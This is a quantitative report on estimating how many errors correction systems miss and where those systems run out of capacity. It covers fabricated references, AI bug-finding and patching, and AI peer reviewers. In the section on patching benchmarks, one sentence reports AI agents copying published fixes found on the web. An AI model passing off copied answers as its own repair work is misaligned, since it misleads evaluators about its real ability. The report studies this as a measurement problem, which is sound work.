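**added errors ≈ items now × (flagged share now − flagged share before AI)**

Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of hallucinated references from the rise in unmatched references since AI came into use. Suppose a program can't match 1.0% of references from 2022 and 1.3% of those from 2025. Out of a million references from 2025, 13,000 would be unmatched. About 10,000 of those would probably have gone unmatched anyway, so the estimate would be the remaining 3,000.

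Nobody needs to know the checker's specificity to calculate this, because false positives that are equally common in both years cancel out. The result is still a little too low if the checker misses some errors. Writing the equation for the flagged share once for each year and subtracting one from the other gives:

**change in flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true share**

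With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the 3,000 additional flags would represent about 3,800 additional errors.

The method also attributes to AI any increase over the same period that had another cause. In the example, if slow indexing of new papers had raised the normal unmatched share from 1.0% to 1.1%, the 3,000 would fall to 2,000. Authors may also have started to cite more material that databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that AI is responsible for most of the increase they found. On arXiv, the excess was larger in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Slow indexing wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, though it might if the subfields that use AI most also cite the newest work.

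The error rate may not have been steady before ChatGPT. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged 4.1 mistakes per paper at one conference in 2018 and 5.2 in 2025. If the rate was already rising before ChatGPT, subtracting the 2022 rate from later rates would wrongly attribute the continuation of that trend to AI.

Subtraction also leaves out the errors that were there all along. It suits invented references because there were very few before chatbots, so the increase is nearly the total. It would be a poor way to count misquotations in newspapers, which were already common.

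### Comparing two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch shows roughly what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, works for errors too:

**total ≈ first search's finds × second search's finds ÷ finds in both**

Suppose one person finds 60 errors in an archive, another finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. The first person found 15 of the second person's 50, or 30%, so the first person's 60 errors are probably about 30% of all the errors, for a total of about 200. Together they have found 95 different errors, leaving about 105 that neither has seen.

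This assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an error on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If both people use the same tool, they might share 40 finds instead of 15, which would lower the estimate to 75. Together they would have found 70 different errors, so the search would look almost finished, even though the archive may still contain 200.

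Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, 2004). The engineers treat each inspector's list as a separate catch. Results are mixed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were much too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed correcting the result with a factor based on experience. Some faults are easy for everyone to spot, which makes the lists overlap more than they should.

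Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether the method could count the AI agent actions missing from every log, in a setting where the true total was known. In the main test, two activity logs lost records in the same outages. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents' actions had left behind, raised that to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. In separate simulations, the estimate failed for several other reasons, and the output showed no sign of the failures.

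False positives, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that appear in wildlife surveys when a genetic test misreads a sample. Nobody catches a ghost twice, so ghosts increase the number of finds without increasing the overlap. In the example with 60 and 50 finds, suppose 25 of the second person's 50 were false positives and the 15 shared finds were all real. The estimate should then be 100, not 200. Failing to recognise that two reports describe the same error also makes the estimate too high.

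Little work seems to apply capture-recapture to published errors. Theodoro cites a 2026 study that used the method to estimate how much an AI security audit had missed, and a project that used it to count mislabelled data. The project's intervals were too wide to improve on a plain count.

### What duplicate vulnerability reports mean

Duplicate vulnerability reports to the Linux kernel and curl provide the overlap needed for a capture-recapture estimate. If the people reporting worked independently, frequent duplicates would suggest that few vulnerabilities remained. But many of them use similar AI tools, so the overlap is likely to be too high and the estimate of remaining vulnerabilities too low.

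*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI searches for bugs overlap. The team collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source programs at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, then had AI models search the old code. If nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had all found a bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too. If none of the nine had found it, the chance was 5%. If the models had picked bugs of each type at random, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% in both cases.

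Their figures also show how much the estimate depends on the choice of second search. A typical Luna run reported 2,774 bugs, and a second run repeated about 57% of them. Capture-recapture on the two runs gives 2,774 ÷ 0.57, or about 4,900 bugs. But Luna found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Using the maintainers' fixes as the second search gives 2,774 ÷ 0.076, or about 36,500 bugs.

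Neither total is reliable. The lower one leaves out the bugs that Luna tends to miss in every run. The higher one includes some false positives and depends on the assumption that maintainers and AI models look for the same things. Paina and colleagues found that the models reported more wrong calculations, while maintainers more often fixed programs that couldn't handle some kinds of input. The true number could still be far above 4,900, and no one could tell from the two Luna runs alone.

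Using several AI models helps less than one might hope. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 known vulnerabilities. The best model found 65 in four passes. On average, one pass found 68% of what a model found in four. If that holds for the best model, each of its passes found about 44, and the usual capture-recapture calculation for four passes gives a total of about 66, almost 30 too low. One pass from each of four leading models together found 68 on average, only three more than the best model found in four passes. The ten models' forty passes combined still missed 11.

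Even that test probably makes AI searches look more thorough than they are. The researchers' own company, AISLE, had found all 95 vulnerabilities with AI, so the test left out any that no AI system can find.

Frequent duplicates on the kernel's list therefore suggest that people have already reported much of what current tools find easily, not that the code has few flaws left. The number of flaws fixed in each kernel version was still rising months after duplicates began to appear daily.

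Duplicates can still help a maintainer predict how many of the next reports will describe new flaws. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that the next user will meet an undiscovered bug by dividing the number of bugs that exactly one user has met by the number of users. In simulations, the estimate was always slightly too high, which makes it cautious. A maintainer could do something similar with reports. If 30 of the last 100 described a flaw that nobody else had reported, about 30 of the next 100 should be new. That forecast would no longer hold once a more capable model started looking for flaws.

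A better estimate of the total would need a second search that works differently from the first. For example, a team could test a random part of the kernel by feeding it unusual input, without seeing the AI reports, and then compare the bugs it found with those the AI reported in that part.

### Comparing items of the same age

Some errors are uncorrected only because not enough time has passed. A simple adjustment for lag is:

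**eventual corrections ≈ corrections so far ÷ share that normally arrive by that age**

Retraction counts can make recent papers look better than they are, because there has been less time to retract them. Suppose a journal publishes the same number of papers every year, and by the end of 2026 it has retracted 25 papers from 2020 and six from 2024. Two years after publication, it had retracted only five of the 2020 papers, or 20% of the 25, so the 2024 papers are slightly worse at the same age. If they follow the same course, the journal will have retracted about 30 of them by the end of 2030.

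The adjustment assumes that corrections arrive at the same pace as before. If new software now finds problems sooner, the six retractions might be 40% of the eventual number instead of 20%, and the total would be 15. Mass retractions also disrupt the pattern, so a pace measured during the wave of late 2023 would not apply to a quieter period.

Paina and colleagues applied the same idea to their 2,457 bugs. From the pace of the fixes, they estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs in the old code within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. The first 18 months would account for only 26% to 34% of the ten-year total. These estimates extrapolate a long way from 18 months of data, and their ranges cover only the uncertainty within the model.

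A study of lag also needs to include items that haven't been corrected yet. Shi and colleagues did this for retracted papers on Wikipedia with survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. They counted a citation that was still uncorrected in October 2024 as having lasted at least until then. Of the 762 citations in one analysis, editors had corrected 484. Leaving out the other 278 would have made Wikipedia's corrections look much faster than they are.

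Adjusting for lag predicts future corrections, but it doesn't estimate the total number of errors. The 30 expected retractions exclude any errors that nobody will ever notice.

### How well the total is known in each case

The eight correction systems differ greatly in how much anyone knows about the errors they have missed. The table starts with the best-known total.

| Case | Best evidence about the total | Main gap |
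|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | Large audits and several hand counts | The two large audits' rates differ about 20-fold |
| Newspaper stories | Random samples checked by people named in them | Almost two decades old, and nothing on AI-assisted stories |
| Scientific papers | Lists of suspect papers, and audits by AI checkers | The true number of fake papers may be many times the number listed |
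| Open-source software | AI scans, and tests on known flaws | Searchers tend to miss the same flaws |
| Published vulnerabilities and patches | Scans for known flaws on organisations' machines | Flaws nobody has found yet |
| Laws and technical standards | Complete lists of official corrections | No audit of texts without a correction |
| Recalled products | Clinical studies of some devices, and companies' own records | Wrong outputs that nobody recognises or reports |
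| Court filings | Decisions that mention invented citations | No random sample of filings |

The most reliable estimate is for fabricated references, despite the 20-fold gap, because researchers understand much of the reason for the gap and hand counts help to narrow it. For 2005, the most reliable estimate would be for newspapers. In science, Bianchi and colleagues' data give a usable estimate of small mistakes in AI papers, but the number of fraudulent papers is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

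The order of the lower half is debatable. Patches and official errata look better if the question is how many *known* errors remain in use, because those errors are already listed and a program can search for each one, as Gracia's did. Such a search doesn't show how many mistakes in EU law nobody has noticed.

Court filings are at the bottom of the table, although a citation is much easier to check than a medical scan. An audit of randomly chosen briefs could move courts close to the top.

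### What a change in the correction rate can show

A correction rate always gives a minimum. If a publisher corrects 3% of its items and the corrections are sound, at least 3% of the items contained an error. Anything beyond that depends on coverage:

**correction coverage = correction rate ÷ true share of items with an error**

A rising correction rate can mean more errors, better detection or a greater willingness to act. The rate alone doesn't show which, but it does rule some things out. Suppose each item contains at most one error, the share of items corrected rises from 1% to 3%, and the publisher says its error rate hasn't risen. If the publisher is right, the share of errors it corrects must have at least tripled. That share can't exceed 100% now, so it was at most a third before, and at least two thirds of errors used to go uncorrected.

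A flat rate of corrections per published item means that corrections have kept pace with output, but not necessarily with errors. If the share of items with an error has doubled and the correction rate hasn't changed, the share of those items that get corrected has halved. If the number of corrections is flat while output grows, the correction rate is falling.

A falling correction rate is the hardest to interpret. The work may have improved, the corrections desk may be overwhelmed, or the newest items may be too recent to have been corrected. Comparing items of the same age rules out the last explanation. To separate the other two, the same checker needs to audit random samples from before and after the fall. If the true share of items with errors fell by the same proportion as the correction rate, the work improved and coverage, the share of errors that get corrected, held steady. If the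 true share didn't change, the correction rate fell only because coverage did.

Such an audit can be small. The two hypothetical publishers each made 40 corrections to 10,000 items, although one had errors in 10% of its items and the other in 2%. A careful reader who checked 200 random items from each would expect to find about 20 items with errors at the first and four at the second.

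## Where correction systems run out of capacity

Checking 200 random items takes staff time, and a busy corrections desk may have none to spare. Even a desk that can handle more reports than it receives on average can build up a queue, because reports arrive unevenly.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a team can handle 10 reports a week and receives fewer than that. Queueing theory gives the average time from the arrival of a report to its outcome:

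**average time in weeks = 1 ÷ (reports the team can handle per week − reports it receives per week)**

| Reports received per week | Average time to deal with one | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | one week | 9 |
| 9.5 | two weeks | 19 |
| 12 | keeps rising | grows by 104 a year |

Going from 8 reports to 9.5 adds 19% to the load and quadruples the time each report takes.

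The formula assumes that reports arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times also vary at random, and that the team takes everything from one queue in order of arrival. Real reports often come in bursts, like the 18 that curl received in a day, and bursts make the wait longer. The formula also assumes that the team never hurries. An overloaded team may keep up by checking less carefully, which leads to bad decisions rather than a backlog.

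A backlog can outlast the surge that caused it. If a team that can handle 10 reports a week receives 12 a week for a year, 104 will be waiting at the end. If the number then drops back to 8, the team can clear only two of the waiting reports a week, so clearing the backlog takes another year.

False reports use up the same capacity as real ones. If four of the eight weekly reports are real, the team corrects four errors a week. Suppose four more false reports now arrive every week, making 12. The team still gets through 10, but only a third of them are real, so it corrects about 3.3 errors a week instead of four. (This assumes that a false report takes as long to handle as a real one.)

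### The first step to fail

The eight correction systems fail at different steps.

| System | Step that fails first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Noticing and reporting | About one in ten people who found an error in a story had told the paper |
| Scientific papers | Investigating and acting | Journals had retracted 34% of papers that volunteers linked through duplicated images |
| Fabricated references | Acting | Publishers had acted on 1.6% of affected papers |
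| Court filings | Checking by opponents and judges | In one appeal, about half the cases in a brief were faulty, and the court had to find this out itself |
| Open-source software | Reviewing reports and designing patches | Maintainers had replied to 71% of Anthropic's reports and patched 12% |
| US vulnerability database | Analysis | NIST's record pace would cover about one in five new entries |
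| Recalled products | Recognising a wrong output as a fault | Only 26 of 903 AI medical devices had reports of problems with their output |
| Laws and standards | Reaching the copies | A legal dataset still had the wrong text for 95.5% of the corrections searched |

Backlogs cause only some of these failures. Open-source maintainers and NIST's analysts have more work than they can do, and more staff would help. Newspapers corrected four of the 130 stories that people had complained about, but nothing suggests that the desks were too busy to correct more. Errata have no backlog because nobody has the job of taking each correction to the copies. At journals, investigations take a lot of work, but publishers also worry about lawsuits. AI that speeds up the work will help most where there are backlogs.

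### Relieving one step moves the queue

Suppose a team receives 16 error reports a week, half of them correct, and can check 10 reports and fix six errors. The checkers pass on about five real errors a week, and the fixers can repair them all. If an AI tool doubles the team's checking capacity to 20, the checkers get through all 16 reports and pass on eight real errors, but the fixers can still repair only six. Corrections rise by only about a fifth, and a backlog of confirmed errors grows by two a week.

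Software security has run into a similar limit. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. In November it called human triage the "rate limiting step" of its programme. It sent 63% of its reports straight to maintainers, which spares the outside firms work but leaves the maintainers to weed out any false positives.

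The security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI have tried to reduce maintainers' work through a programme called Patch the Planet. An engineer spends a week on a project and both checks what the AI models find and helps to write the patches. Maintainers had merged 37 patches when the programme launched, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). A later, undated count in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 issues reported, 679 patches written and 472 merged.

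That is 23% of the reported issues, about twice the share for Anthropic's programme, but projects apply to join Patch the Planet, so they may be more willing to cooperate. The other 1,376 issues still need patches. Even with paid experts and strong models, writing patches is slower than finding flaws.

### AI as a reader of published papers

AI could also expand correction by finding errors in old papers that nobody has time to reread, but in 2025 it was bad at finding serious ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a test of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt an erratum or a retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and no more than 6.1% of any model's flags matched a known error, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). An editor would have had to read at least 16 flags on average to find one known error, though some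 of the other flags may have pointed to real errors that nobody had listed.

Results for smaller mistakes were much better. Experts confirmed 83% of the flags they checked for Bianchi and colleagues, whose checker cost less than 50 cents a paper. It also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were right, so about two thirds of the mistakes came with a usable correction. Some of the false alarms had mundane causes. One paper used an unusual letter for a quantity, and in another the software that read the PDF had dropped a square root sign. The Black Spatula Project, which also uses AI to search papers for errors, had a false alarm rate of around 10%, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*

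*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) is the most careful test of false positives. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the preprints to 12 AI reviewers. The best reviewer in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and a different reviewer did best in machine learning, finding 81%. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found almost none.

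The team also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, but 30% of the mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Those figures need some caution because the team judged the mathematics flags with part of Skepthical, its own AI reviewer and one of the 12 tested. AI models also judged most of the other flags, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

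The same test had somewhat encouraging results for citations that don't support the claim. Skepthical, which has to download and read each cited paper it checks, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 27%. Another system, Claude Code, could also have downloaded the papers but never did. Reading the papers made no clear difference in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already.

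AI that checks analysis code also raises too many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2026 study in which AI reviewers caught planted statistical flaws almost every time but flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts.

Systems that find more errors tend to make more comments. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. Litvak identifies verification as the bottleneck, both in the test and in general.

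That verification can cost far more than the search. Bianchi and colleagues' checker produced about 11,650 flags on 2,500 papers for less than $1,250. If an expert needed 15 minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

An editor who wants to start with the worst papers can't identify them just by whether they were flagged, because the checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers. Thelwall gave three older models the full text of articles from eight journals, and all three flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles. The number of errors flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal.

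Asking the AI to rate severity works better. Among the mistakes experts confirmed, Bianchi and colleagues' checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 in common. An editor who read only the checker's 76 would have seen nearly three quarters of the mistakes the reviewers considered substantive.

AI can therefore detect many more problems in published papers, and it is probably already good enough to help authors catch them before publication. There is much less evidence that it will increase corrections. None of these studies measured how many flagged problems led to a published correction, and journals already leave many well-documented complaints unresolved.

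### Patches written by AI

A patch is more useful than a flag because it includes part of the repair. Programmers usually propose one as a pull request, which a maintainer can merge into the program or close. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that maintainers had merged 71% of them. They merged 84% of those for documentation but only 64% of those for bug fixes.

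The overall figure depends heavily on one product, OpenAI's Codex, which made nearly two thirds of the pull requests. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of those from the other four agents combined.

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests from the same collection. Maintainers merged these less often than the agents' other work and took longer over them. Many added tests, documentation or safer settings rather than fixing a specific vulnerability. Siddiq and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of those by people.

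A pull request can be closed for reasons other than a bad patch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that read rejected pull requests by hand and found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning them, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. The abandonment suggests a shortage of reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests and concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to judge the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research showing that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review, and that merging is weak evidence of later code quality.

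METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI patches without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that about half of the patches that passed automated tests would not have been merged. That figure is adjusted for the inconsistency of the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejections were about style. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer usually would.

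AI-written security patches have done badly in direct tests. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 24.8% of patches were fully correct, while 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. In a larger 1Password study of 6,080 patches by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 26.0% were fully correct (Tarre, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*, 2026). Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both (1Password, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*).

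The 1Password study used only six vulnerabilities, all of which needed changes in several places, so results would probably be better for ordinary flaws. The study also left out stronger models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, according to CyberScoop.

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The developers' patch stopped the crash and still accepted a number paired with a digit written as text, which PHP is meant to allow. A more defensive patch also stopped the crash but rejected that valid combination. Both passed the project's existing tests, and only a new test that the developers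 had written for their own fix exposed the second patch's error.

Le and colleagues collected 112 real bugs for which developers' tests existed. AI patches often stopped the known crash, but few passed those tests, and newer models did only slightly better. However, the models in the main experiments and case studies date from 2025. In several cases the AI agent searched the web for the bug and copied the published fix, which would overstate its ability to repair new flaws.

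Whether an AI patch saves a maintainer time depends on how long it takes to review. If the maintainer recognises every wrong patch and learns nothing from it, the patches save time on average when:

**time to review one patch < share of patches that are right × time to write one**

If 26% of patches are right, reviewing them saves the maintainer time only if each review takes less than about a quarter of the time needed to write a patch. If 70% are right, a review can take up to about 70% of that time. This calculation leaves out the harm done when the maintainer accepts a wrong patch.

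Companies can raise the share of good patches that maintainers receive by checking patches before sending them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which finds bugs by feeding programs unusual input, now attaches patches by the AI agent CodeMender to some of its reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026) admit in *From Finding to Fixing* that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more time than they saved. Google therefore tests each patch, has its own engineers review it, and sends none to projects that restrict AI code. The patches address only memory errors in C or C++ programs.

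These programmes publish their successes more readily than their failures. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind's CodeMender Becomes AI Co-Developer for Open Source Security Fixes* (2025) reports that CodeMender had 72 fixes accepted in six months, but gives no number for rejections. In Trail of Bits' count, merged and open patches add up to the total written, so any rejected patches are missing. Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of its Chrome browser, with AI drafting fixes for most vulnerabilities. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) criticises Google for not reporting how many of the fixes it had to undo.

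### Which steps need a person

Some steps need particular people because nobody else has the information or authority. If an interview wasn't recorded, only the people in it know what the source said. Sometimes only the researchers who wrote a paper have its original data. A hospital has to let somebody in to repair its equipment. When the documentation is unclear, the maintainers have to decide what their program is meant to do. Better models can speed up these steps but can't replace the people.

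People do other steps only because current rules require it. Google describes its engineers' review of patches as a temporary measure. A program can look up the citations in a court filing, although a person has to answer for them. A program could probably also match product names for NIST's analysts.

Judging how much an error matters is harder to classify. AI can rate severity, but Bianchi and colleagues' human reviewers sometimes disagreed about which mistakes were substantive, so there was no settled standard to test the AI against. People have to choose the standard, even if software then applies it. A program could also recommend a fine or a finding of misconduct, but the accused should be able to challenge the decision with a person who is responsible for it.

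Before dropping a human check that only a rule requires, an organisation should measure what the check catches. Judging by 1Password's test, removing human review of difficult security patches would be reckless. Letting software confirm that a cited paper exists is much safer, provided the software also compares the authors and title, and a person looks at the references it can't find.

### What the responses relieve

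Overloaded correction systems have tried several responses, and each leaves some errors uncorrected.

| Response | Step it relieves | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks before publication | All later steps, by reducing errors | Errors the software can't recognise, and everything already published |
| Making the submitter supply proof or a fix | Checking and repair | Plausible but wrong fixes, and real errors whose finders can't meet the demand |
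| Ranking by risk | Analysis and triage | Low-ranked errors, including some with the wrong rank |
| Penalties | All later steps, if they deter | Errors by people who don't know about the penalty or don't expect to get caught |
| Closing intake | Every step inside the organisation | Everything people would have reported in the meantime |
| Random audits | Noticing | Errors outside the sample |

Automatic checks before publication look like the most worthwhile option, because the author is still there to answer questions. In the first queue example, a check that prevented a quarter of the 12 weekly reports would cut them to nine, and the team could deal with each in about a week. But the tests of reference checkers showed that checks also produce false alarms. Two economics societies plan to add the commercial AI reviewer Refine.ink to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, it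 found 57 of the 100 planted errors, at about $50 a paper.

Asking reporters for proof works well when the proof is easier to check than the claim. A reproducible crash is good evidence of a bug, so the Linux kernel developers ask for a tested demonstration. The crash is weaker evidence that the bug matters. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said that other AI-generated reports are usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Asking for a fix as well shifts more of the work to the reporter, but a wrong patch can take longer to assess than a plain report.

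Ranking can protect the most urgent cases even in an overloaded system. Suppose three of the 12 weekly reports are serious, and the team drops everything else when one arrives. A serious report then takes an average of 1 ÷ (10 − 3) weeks, or one day. The team has capacity for only seven of the other nine, so their backlog grows by two a week. Ranking doesn't reduce the total backlog, but it shifts the delay to the reports where it should do least harm. This depends on recognising serious reports quickly and correctly, and outside reviewers often disagreed with the severity ratings that Anthropic's model gave.

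Penalties take little work when they deter people, but imposing one requires somebody to find the error, prove it and hear the accused person's response, which can add work to a system short of investigators. Badalova and Mayr cite a report that researchers who use invented references now face a ban from arXiv. The threat will probably make regular users more careful, but it will do less to deter a paper mill that can submit under another name.

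Curl's maintainers got a rest when they stopped accepting reports, and no surge of reports followed. Few other correction systems could do the same. A court can't stop accepting filings for a month, and a car regulator that ignored complaints would leave cars with a dangerous fault on the road.

Random audits increase a team's workload before they reduce it. If the team that receives eight reports a week spends a tenth of its time on audits, its capacity falls from 10 to nine, and the average time to deal with a report doubles from half a week to a week. Audits can therefore slow a busy team considerably. But newspapers and courts mostly lack reports of their errors, and audits are one of the few ways to find errors without relying on complaints.
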